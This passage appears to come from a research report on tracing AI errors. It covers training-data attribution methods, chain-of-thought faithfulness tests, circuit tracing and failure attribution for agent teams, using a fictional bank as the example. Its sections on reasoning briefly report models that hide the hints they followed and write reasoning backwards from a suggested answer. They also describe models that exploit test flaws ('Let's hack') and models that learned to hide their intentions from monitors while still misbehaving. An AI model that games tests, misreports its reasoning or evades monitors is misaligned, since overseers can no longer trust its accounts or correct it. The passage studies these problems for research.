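| None | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | Refuse |
| Any one labelled "default" | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | Approve |
| Any one labelled "repaid" | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | Refuse |

Removing the false default from the training data reverses the refusal, but so does removing either of the true defaults. The test shows which borrowers affected the decision, and the bank has to check their payment histories to learn which label is false.

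Removing an example can also have a different effect from correcting it. If a sixth borrower also had a default label, the rate would be 4/6, or about 0.67. Removing any one borrower with a default label would leave 3/5, or 0.6, and the model would still refuse the applicant. But correcting the false label would give 3/6, or 0.5, and the model would approve the applicant.

### Influence functions

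With only five borrowers, it is easy to leave out each one in turn and retrain the model. One dataset that Koh and Liang used had 55,000 images of handwritten digits. If training took an hour, retraining the model without each image in turn would take more than six years.

They therefore adapted influence functions, a technique from statistics that estimates the effect of a removal from a single trained model. Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model is about its training examples. An influence function estimates how far those parameters would move if one example counted slightly less. For a training example *z*, one of *n*, removing it changes the loss on a test case *t* by approximately

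(1/n) × ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It measures how that loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, and it tends to be large when the model fits the example badly.
- H is the Hessian, which describes how sharply the average loss curves as the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the example's pull into an estimated shift in the parameters. The shift is small where the other examples hold the parameters firmly in place.
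- ∇L(t) converts that shift into a change in the loss on the test case.
- 1/n is the example's share of the training data.

A positive result means the model would do worse on the test case without the example. Koh and Liang's own formula has a minus sign and no 1/n because it describes giving the example more weight.

The model with five borrowers has one parameter, the default rate of 0.6. A default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0, and the loss is half the squared difference between the label and the rate. H is then 1, and the gradient for a default is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The estimated shift from removing a default is (1/5) × (−0.4) = −0.08, which gives a rate of 0.52. The true rate after the removal is 0.5, so the estimate is close, but it wrongly implies that the refusal would stand. With thousands of borrowers this error would be tiny. All three default labels get the same estimate, so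 the estimates still do not distinguish the false one.

The Hessian of a model with a million parameters has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoided building it by computing only its product with particular lists of numbers, which takes much less computation. The mathematics assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum into a probability, can meet these conditions, but neural networks usually do not.

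### TracIn and TRAK

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed a method called TracIn that follows the training process instead of imagining a removal. Models usually learn in many small steps, each of which adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on a few examples. Whenever a step uses example *z*, the loss on the test case may rise or fall, and TracIn adds up these changes. Tracking every step would be impractical, so the method uses checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

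TracIn(z, t) = Σᵢ ηᵢ × ∇L(wᵢ, z) · ∇L(wᵢ, t)

Here wᵢ stands for the parameters at checkpoint *i*, and ηᵢ is the training step size at that checkpoint. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning from *z* also improved the model on *t*, and the score rises. The formula needs no Hessian, but the developer must have kept the checkpoints.

Garima and colleagues also point out that leave-one-out retraining can fail when the data contain copies of an example, because deleting one copy may change nothing even when the copies together have a large effect on the model. TracIn scores each copy for the training steps that used it.

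A more computationally intensive approach, called datamodels, trains thousands of models on random subsets of the data and works out which examples best predict the differences between them. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, aimed for similar accuracy with only a handful of trained models. Their method shortens each example's gradient with a random projection, which compresses long lists of numbers while roughly preserving how similar they are to each other. It then treats the network as a logistic regression on these shortened gradients, because statisticians already have a good formula for removing an example from a logistic regression.

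To test attribution methods, Park and colleagues train new models on random subsets of the data. For each subset, they add up the scores the method gives its examples, then check whether the totals rank the subsets in the same order as the models' actual outputs. TRAK could match datamodels on this test while running 100 to 1,000 times faster. The test is demanding because methods must predict the results of real retraining, but each subset leaves out many examples at once, so a method could do well and still misjudge the effect of a single example.

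### Finding wrong labels

Influence scores can help an investigator find false labels by measuring how much each training example affects the model's prediction for that same example. A mislabelled example often looks unlike the others with its label, so the model may predict that label only because the example was in the training data.

Koh and Liang tried this on 4,147 emails labelled as spam or not spam, after reversing 10 per cent of the labels. They found the reversed labels faster when they started with the highest-scoring emails than when they checked at random or started with the emails the model fitted worst.

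Garima and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10 per cent of CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training pictures. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50 per cent for influence functions and one other method. Someone who checked those 10,000 pictures would find more than 4,000 of the 5,000 mistakes, but at least half of the pictures would have correct labels. Correcting the mistakes also improved the model's accuracy on new pictures.

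Those searches covered a whole dataset, but in another experiment Koh and Liang worked backwards from one wrong prediction. They had data on 20,000 diabetic patients, including 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted to hospital soon after leaving. They deleted the records of 20 children who had not been readmitted, which left four children, three of them readmitted. A model trained on the remaining data made wrong predictions for many other children.

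The model's weights did little to reveal the problem, because 14 of its 127 inputs had a larger weight than the one for being a child. But when the researchers calculated which training examples had influenced the prediction for one misjudged child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next example. The records of all four were correct. The error came from the absence of the other 20 children, and attribution cannot score missing examples. It directed the researchers to the right group of patients, but they would still have had to notice that most of the children were missing.

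### Deep networks and the question of retraining

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the results of actual retraining. The two matched closely for logistic regression. For a small neural network with about 2,600 parameters, the correlation was 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that this success did not extend to larger networks. For the handwritten digit that each network got most wrong, they compared the estimates for the 40 most influential training images with the results of retraining. The correlation was 0.95 for a small network but 0.24 for the much deeper ResNet-50. Correlations were higher on CIFAR-10, where ResNet-50 reached 0.46, and varied with the training settings and the test image.

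On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15, partly because of the retraining itself. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model a little longer on all the images, its loss on one test image changed considerably. Such a change can hide the effect of removing a single training image.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the estimates accurately predict something other than the result of retraining. Retraining a neural network from scratch can produce quite different parameters that fit the data equally well. An influence function estimates what would happen if someone adjusted the existing model to fit one example less well, while keeping its parameters and its other predictions close to what they were. The table shows how well influence estimates correlated with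 each kind of result for networks trained on handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the existing parameters | Adjusting the existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues removed only 20 examples for each network, so the retraining figures are rough, but the contrast with the last column is too large to be chance. They argue that the adjusted model is good enough for purposes such as finding mislabelled examples. This is a fair defence of using influence to decide which records to check first, but it doesn't help a bank predict whether its next model would approve the applicant, because the bank will produce that model by retraining.

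### Estimates for large language models

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence functions can find the training sentences behind the answers of small language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They chose a grammatical construction or a fact, such as the capital of Poland, and trained a second model without the sentences that contained it. They kept only the questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For these questions, a good method should rank the removed sentences among the most influential.

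For one construction, as in "there are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences came from the removed set. The highest figures were 30 per cent for words such as "himself" and 35 per cent for facts. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris without France. Such sentences may have influenced the model, but they would not help an investigator find the page that contained a false claim.

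Facts were also hard to remove. The model trained on Wikipedia had learned about a fifth of the 3,221 facts that the text supported well. When the researchers removed the supporting sentences, fewer than half of the learned facts disappeared. So even if a developer deleted every page stating a falsehood and retrained the model, it might still repeat the falsehood.

Studies of larger models have had similar difficulties. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. In another study they cite, an ordinary keyword search was better than attribution at finding text that stated a fact. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports recent findings that influence estimates can match only weakly what happens when developers change a language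 model's data. According to *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a 2025 comparison called DATE-LM found that no method was best at every task.

Tracing takes a lot of computing even at small scale. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 hours of computing on graphics processors, including failed runs, and scored a sample of about five million sentences instead of the full text. Most methods also need a gradient for each traced output. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) describes computing one for every user query to a large model as prohibitive, and proposes doing most of the work in advance so that each query requires only two ordinary runs of the model. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that inaccurate estimates could lead to "unwarranted blame", for instance of whoever supplied the data.

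### Matching text with OLMoTrace

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) looks for passages in a language model's response that also appear word for word in the model's training data. It does not estimate influence, which the paper treats as intractable for trillions of tokens. The tool works with OLMo, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data.

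The tool finds the longest matching passages and keeps those made up of the least common words. For each one, it retrieves up to ten documents and ranks them by how well they fit the conversation. A sorted index let it trace a response in 4.46 seconds on average, across training data of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. When OLMo generated the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, for example, a user could open a document with the same words and often find the address of the original web page.

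Liu and colleagues caution against treating a matching document as a cause of the response, or as evidence that the response is true. If the model repeats a false claim, the matching document may be one of many that made the claim, and the model may have learned more from documents that worded it differently.

Small changes in wording can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first for longer pieces of code with renamed variables. Decisions are even harder to match. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on an OLMo model's answers to moral questions, and only about 1 per cent of the matching tokens were in the decision itself, while most were in the reasoning before it. A verdict such as "refuse" is too short and common for a text match to reveal where it came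 from.

### Who has the data

All these methods require the training data, and most also require the model's parameters. Liu and colleagues note that the training data for modern language models are often proprietary. The developer can run OLMoTrace or calculate influence, but a bank that rents the model, a customer or an ombudsman cannot do so without the developer's help.

A bank that trained its own credit model is in a much better position. It has the records, and if the model is a logistic regression, the influence estimates are likely to be accurate. It can probably also correct a suspicious label and retrain the model, which would show directly whether the label mattered.

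### A repair tested by retraining

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) provides the best evidence that attribution can lead to a repair in a language model. It examines a fault in OLMo 2 that nobody had deliberately introduced. The model refused most harmful requests but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit.

The researchers suspected the preference data, which consist of 378,341 pairs of responses, each with one response marked as better. They ranked the pairs using activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They calculated the average difference in activations between complying and refusing over 150 prompts, then looked for training pairs with a similar difference between the response marked as better and the other one. In some of the pairs they found, a harmful answer was marked as better than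 a refusal.

Xiao and Aranguri then changed 30,000 of the highest-ranked pairs and retrained the model. Removing the pairs reduced harmful responses by 63 per cent. Keeping them but swapping which response was marked as better reduced harmful responses by 78 per cent, to 1.7 per cent of the total. Not counting retraining, ranking all the data cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for asking another language model to judge each pair.

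Retraining makes this evidence convincing. Without it, a high score only suggests which training examples to investigate. For instance, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) examined a training example that taught a model to refuse a request for a story about murdering a warthog. The example also appeared to make the model more willing to comply with requests about copyright permission. The paper treats such findings as hypotheses for retraining studies to test.

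The repair was still imprecise. It changed about 8 per cent of the preference data, probably including many harmless pairs, and some harmful responses remained. Xiao and Aranguri also traced a pattern across many prompts, not the source of one particular response. They were outside researchers repairing their own copy of the model, which was possible because OLMo's developer had released the data, the training software and the intermediate versions. There is much less published evidence of a company using attribution to repair a model that the public relies on.

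Their ranking showed which pairs were faulty but not how they got into the data. That information came from the developer's description of its process, in which 20 language models wrote the responses and another, GPT-4o, graded them. Unless the developer also corrected the grading, the next set of preference data could contain the same mistake.

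## Whether a language model's stated reasoning explains its answer

Large language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to make a separate explanation method unnecessary. This text is called a chain of thought, and developers now train "reasoning models" to write long ones. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimetres. The model typically calculates that the third side is 13, then adds the three sides to get 30. If it had written 16 for the third side, a reader could point to the line with the mistake.

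A chain of thought looks like the ideal account of how a model reached its answer because people can read it, it sets out the steps in order, and the model writes it before the answer. Barez and colleagues estimated that almost a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated the chains as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

Suppose the fictional bank uses a language model to read loan applications and recommend a decision. One file contains a note from a branch employee: "Probably a refusal." The model recommends refusal, and its reasoning cites the applicant's short credit history. An investigator has to ask whether this reasoning influenced the recommendation, and whether it omits something that did, such as the note.

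### Hints that models follow without mentioning

Researchers usually look for omissions by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

In an early version of this test in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models often chose that position for new questions, but their stated reasoning never mentioned the pattern and supported whichever option they had chosen. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a set of tasks.

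In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the same six types on 12 models whose parameters are public. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each type, and the hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The table gives the lowest and highest rates from *Lie to Me*, along with results from Anthropic and from another study, by James Chua and Owain Evans.

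| Model | Study | Influential hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Anthropic | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chua and Evans | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chua and Evans | 7% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Young | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Young | 89.9% |

Training seems to matter more than size. Young found that a model's family and training method were better predictors than its parameter count of how often it acknowledged hints. The type of hint also matters. Models acknowledged only 53.9 per cent of the hints that appealed to their tendency to agree with the user.

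The two figures for DeepSeek-R1 show how much the result depends on the test. It also depends on the method used to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three automated methods, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On the hints about agreeing with the user, two of the methods gave the same classification barely more often than chance would predict.

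A keyword search also found that about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the answers that followed them. Young takes this to mean that models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers, though some of the gap may arise because short answers have less room for it. Either way, a loan officer who reads only the final recommendation could miss an influence that the model had acknowledged in its chain of thought.

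Mehta (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran a similar test on more than 9,000 cases and also found systematic under-reporting. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that such tests wrongly count incomplete accounts as unfaithful, since any short text has to leave out much of what a model computed. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they could use more computation.

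This is a fair defence of the models, since an account can be accurate but incomplete. An incomplete account is less helpful to an investigator, because the omitted influence may be the fault she is looking for. The hint test also detects only influences that researchers planted, so it cannot show how often a model omits an influence that nobody suspects.

### Editing the reasoning

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning influences its answer by changing that reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a large language model on eight multiple-choice tasks. In one problem, 30 per cent of a population owned a television and 24 per cent of those owners had at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2 per cent of the population had at least four. The researchers then changed 24 to 20 in its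 reasoning and let the model continue from there. It calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent, so its answer depended on the written reasoning.

Researchers also cut the model's reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer. The full reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of science questions. Reasoning was more useful for algebra, where it raised accuracy from 28 to 43 per cent, than for the easiest science questions, where the model scored 96 per cent with or without it. These accuracy gains do not fully explain the difference, because the model also relied heavily on its reasoning in a logic test where reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

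Two further tests checked whether the benefit came from something other than the content of the reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots allowed the model the same amount of computation but did not improve its accuracy. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which suggests that the benefit did not come from information encoded in the choice of words. Barez and colleagues cite later work in which models did benefit from meaningless filler, particularly after special training, so the dots result may not hold for every model.

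Most of these results are averages over many questions, but an investigator needs to explain one wrong answer. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) adapts the tests to single answers. In one test, filler replaces everything after a certain step, and the replaced steps count as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. This rule is harsh on reasoning that reaches its result early and then checks it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) goes further by comparing the model's internal states before and after a step is corrupted, but only in cases where the final answer is correct.

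Wrong answers may be harder to interpret because a mistake in the stated reasoning does not always cause a mistake in the answer. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found models that made an error and later continued as if they had not. In the triangle problem, for example, a model might calculate 16 for the third side and then add 13 without mentioning the change. An investigator who found a false statement in a model's reasoning for refusing a loan would have to correct the statement and rerun the model before concluding that the statement caused the refusal.

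### Explanation or useful evidence

Barez and colleagues consider a chain of thought faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and nothing relevant is left out. They doubt that current models can meet this standard reliably. A language model carries out many calculations in parallel, while its text presents one line of reasoning. To find the square root of 144, it might recall the answer, calculate it and recognise a similar problem at once, so deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" from the text may not change the answer.

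Engineers who trust a model's stated reasoning may repair the wrong thing. For example, a self-driving car's vision system might detect a cyclist but classify him as a road sign, while the model's stated reasoning is that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed this would look for a failure to detect the cyclist, although the failure was in the classification.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that a model's stated reasoning can be valuable even when it is incomplete. They want automated monitors to check it for signs of misbehaviour, alongside other safety measures. Some models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. AI agents use tools to carry out a series of actions, and when one fails at a task, investigators also read its reasoning to work out why.

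Their main argument is that a model must write out at least some of its reasoning on hard enough tasks. Most language models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers to produce each word. If a calculation has more consecutive steps than the layers allow, the model has to use the text as working memory, writing down intermediate results and reading them back. On easier tasks, models may still tend to write out their reasoning, but they do not need to.

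Korbak and colleagues note that existing tests of faithfulness do not distinguish between cases where a model needs to write out its reasoning and cases where it only tends to. A model can copy a hinted answer without any long calculation, so low rates of mentioning the hint are probably weak evidence about hard tasks. This is a good argument when the concern is an elaborate cyberattack, but it helps less with the bank's refusal, because following an employee's note takes hardly any reasoning.

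The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, and Yoshua Bengio is an author of both. Barez and colleagues would keep using chains of thought for communication but would check separately whether they are faithful. Korbak and colleagues accept that harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety.

They also warn that a model's written reasoning may not stay useful. Training that rewards only correct answers could make it drift from ordinary language, and new designs might let models reason without writing anything. Penalising a model for what it writes could teach it to hide its intentions. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained this way wrote innocent-looking reasoning but kept misbehaving. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's reasoning had become less informative to monitors.

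*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes tracking such changes by having another language model rate the text for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Text with high ratings would be a better source of leads, but a persuasive false account could also score well.

### Circuit tracing

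Circuit tracing, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, looks for the steps inside the model instead of relying on what the model writes. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, which works as follows:

1. Build a more readable copy of the model. Researchers train new components, called features, to imitate the layers that process information at each word. A feature often responds to something recognisable, such as Texas. The copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, has 30 million features.
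2. Fit the copy to one prompt. The copy is imperfect, so researchers add correction terms that make its output match the original's. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how the model moves information between words.
3. Draw a graph for one word of the output. It shows which features were active and how much each contributed to the next.
4. Prune the graph. Researchers typically remove nine-tenths of the features and other points in it, which loses about a fifth of the behaviour it explains. They then group related features by hand.
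5. Test the result on the original model by suppressing or replacing features and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* is

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is how active *s* is on this prompt and w(s → t) is how strongly it affects *t*. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input, which has to pass a threshold before the feature becomes active.

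*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, although the trace also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

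The test in the original model is essential. Without the correction terms, Ameisen and colleagues' best copy of a smaller research model chose the same next word on only half of the test prompts. Adding the terms makes the outputs match, but only for the prompt in question, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes. Even then, the copy may compute the output differently from the original model.

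### How a model adds 36 and 59

The same researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated 36 + 59. One set of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another set computed from the final digits, 6 and 9, that the sum ended in 5. The model combined these two results to get 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found a different one inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process.

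If the model had answered 85, its description would suggest that it forgot to carry the 1, but the graph might show that it got the final digit right and the rough size of the sum wrong. A developer who believed the description would look for a carrying step that does not exist.

The model gave this description after its answer, so it was not a chain of thought. But Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mismatch in reasoning written before the answer. They gave the model a problem whose last step was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had worked out the final answer as 4. The model cannot calculate that cosine directly, and the graph showed that it worked backwards from 4 to write 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model changed its reasoning to reach that one.

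On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that the model really did the calculation, and it reached the correct answer whatever the researchers suggested. A reader who saw only the text would have struggled to tell these two cases apart.

### How much circuit tracing covers

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and even in these the graphs captured only a small part of what the model did. They also had a clear idea of what they might find in the cosine problem, which someone investigating an unexplained error would not have.

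Because the original method held attention patterns fixed, it could not show why the model paid attention to the suggested answer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen, et al., 2025) later added attention patterns to the graphs. Anthropic also released tools for making graphs of models with public parameters, and outside researchers have since extended the method.

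*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reduces the labour by using language models to label and group features, but it tested this on only 15 reference graphs from one model, and the grouping ignores where in the prompt a feature is active. Human experts still derive the final circuit in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to a model that also processes images. Long prompts are another obstacle. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses graphs to judge whether model-written code is correct, skipped prompts longer than 550 characters, and a loan file would usually be much longer.

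Other researchers have applied the method to reasoning text. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) draws graphs of what reasoning training changed in a model, for example to study why it writes "Wait" before reconsidering a step. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected words in a chain of thought and produces a compact graph for each sentence.

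*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, October 2026) describes a different method, which translates the model's internal computation into words at each point in its reasoning, then trains a classifier to recognise where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. An investigator could use this to choose which sentence to examine first, although the translation might also be unfaithful.

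### Rationales as an audit trail

In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) propose using the reasons a model gives for its choices as evidence of how people trained it. They gave one version of each of three models extra training (fine-tuning) on short, ordinary rules about fairness and cheating, and another version the same training on rules rewritten to encourage self-interest. They then presented the models with dilemmas, such as whether to reveal or conceal favouritism at work.

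Two of them read a sample of the rationales without knowing which version had produced them. For the LLaMA model, they read about 20 rationales for each combination of training and system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Before fine-tuning, 40 per cent of the rationales cited safety rules and another 40 per cent cited moral principles. After training on the rewritten rules, 85 per cent were self-interested, with phrases such as "protect reputation". Qwen, another model, changed much less, and about 70 per cent of its rationales still cited moral principles.

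The system prompt had an equally large effect. A prompt that encouraged breaking norms made 85 per cent of the original LLaMA model's rationales self-interested, just as fine-tuning had. A prompt that encouraged honesty and fairness made every rationale from the fine-tuned model cite moral principles. An investigator who read only a self-interested rationale therefore could not tell whether to inspect the training data or the system prompt. A rationale that cited moral principles could also conceal the effects of bad training data.

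Nguyen and colleagues also compared the training data with the models' outputs. Words they had chosen as signs of self-interest appeared with similar relative frequency in both, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.90. When they compared phrases that distinguished the two kinds of training, the correlation was negative. Matching vocabulary can suggest which training data to examine, but the researchers already knew which data they had used.

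They accept that a rationale may not describe what the model computed, but reply that accountability depends on the account an actor offers. They treat the AI as a "proxy actor" without claiming that it is responsible for anything. But if the bank gave the model's rationale as its own reason for refusing the applicant, it might be defending the decision with reasons that played no part in it. The rationales from models trained on the rewritten rules were explicit and consistent, which could make a bad decision harder to contest.

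### Tracing one wrong answer

An investigator looking into the fictional bank's recommendation should start with the original chain of thought, if the bank saved it. If the text contains "annual income: €4,000", she can check that figure against the applicant's payslips. The text may also include intermediate conclusions, such as "her income is too low for this loan", which a feature attribution would not contain.

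If every statement in the text is true, she can edit the text and run the model again. If she replaces the sentence about the short credit history with one saying the history is long enough, and the model still recommends a refusal in most runs, the original sentence probably had little effect. She should try several wordings, since Barez and colleagues warn that a model may react to unnatural text rather than to the change in meaning.

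She can then remove the employee's note and let the model reason again from the start. If it recommends a refusal in 18 of 20 runs with the note and 4 of 20 without it, the note influenced the recommendation, even though the reasoning never mentioned it. She can run this test without access to the model's parameters, but she has to either suspect the note first or remove the documents from the file one at a time.

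Circuit tracing might reveal an influence that she had not suspected, but she would need the model's parameters and would have to choose which word of the recommendation to trace. The method is more practical for a developer who can reproduce a recurring fault with a short prompt.

None of these tests would show who put the note in the file or whether the bank meant the model to read it.

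## Tracing failures of AI agents

AI agents use tools to carry out a series of actions, and they often work in teams. When a task fails after dozens of steps, an investigator has to find where it went wrong. She cannot rely on the agents' written reasoning alone, because it may leave out what influenced them.

Suppose the fictional bank uses a team of agents to assess the applicant who earns €48,000 a year and should score 126. Her payslip shows monthly pay of €4,000.

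| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for her annual income, credit history and missed payments |
| 2 | Reader | Opens her payslip and reports an annual income of €4,000 |
| 3 | Reader | Opens her credit report and correctly reports ten years of history and no missed payments |
| 4 | Calculator | Computes a score of 38 |
| 5 | Checker | Repeats the calculation and confirms the score |
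| 6 | Writer | Sends a refusal |

The failure becomes visible at step 6, but it began at step 2. Someone working backwards from the refusal would find a letter that matches the score, a check that confirms it, and correct arithmetic. In a longer run, the planner might respond to the low income by asking for a guarantor, and the agents could spend the next twenty steps on documents nobody needed.

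### The decisive error

Researchers use the term failure attribution for naming the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. They usually look for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. In symbols, the decisive step is

t* = min { t : M(t) = 1 and S(t) = 1 }

where M(t) is 1 if step *t* contains a mistake, and S(t) is 1 if the run succeeds after someone corrects that step and lets the agents continue. In the example, t* is 2, because reporting €48,000 would have led to a score of 126. The condition M(t) = 1 is necessary because a cleverer planner could have prevented the refusal at step 1 by telling the reader to multiply monthly pay by 12, although its actual request contained no mistake.

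To score a method of failure attribution, researchers run it on *N* failed runs and compare its answers with the labels that people gave:

step accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[ t̂ₖ = tₖ* ]

agent accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[ aₖ(t̂ₖ) = aₖ(tₖ*) ]

Here t̂ₖ is the step the method selected in run *k*, aₖ(t) is the agent that acted at step *t*, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A method that selected step 3 in the example would have the right agent but the wrong step. Under these formulas, agent accuracy cannot be lower than step accuracy.

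### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for tracing failures in multi-agent systems. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Annotators labelled each run with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The shorter runs average 9 steps, and the others average 29.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of asking a language model to find the error. They gave it the whole record at once, showed it one step at a time, or repeatedly split the record in half and asked which half contained the error. The best results were 53.5 per cent accuracy in identifying the agent responsible and 14.2 per cent in identifying the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. The leading reasoning models of the time, including OpenAI's o1, were not accurate enough for practical use either.

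Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on Who&When. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the three highest-scoring models.

| Model | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
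| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short runs and 28 long ones. If the sets were that small, Opus 4.8 beat the other two models on long runs by a single correct answer. The improvement since 2025 is too large to attribute to small test sets, although the newer models may have seen parts of the public benchmark in training. An engineer who went straight to the step the best model identified would still look in the wrong place in nearly half of the short runs and about 60 per cent of the long ones.

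### Why the step is harder to find than the agent

Part of the difference is due to chance. In a run with 29 steps and four equally active agents, a random guess would find the right agent 25 per cent of the time and the right step about 3 per cent of the time. If one agent takes most of the steps, a method can often name the right agent without identifying what went wrong. This may be why Gemma 4B, a small model, named the right agent in 60.7 per cent of the long runs but the right step in only 7.1 per cent.

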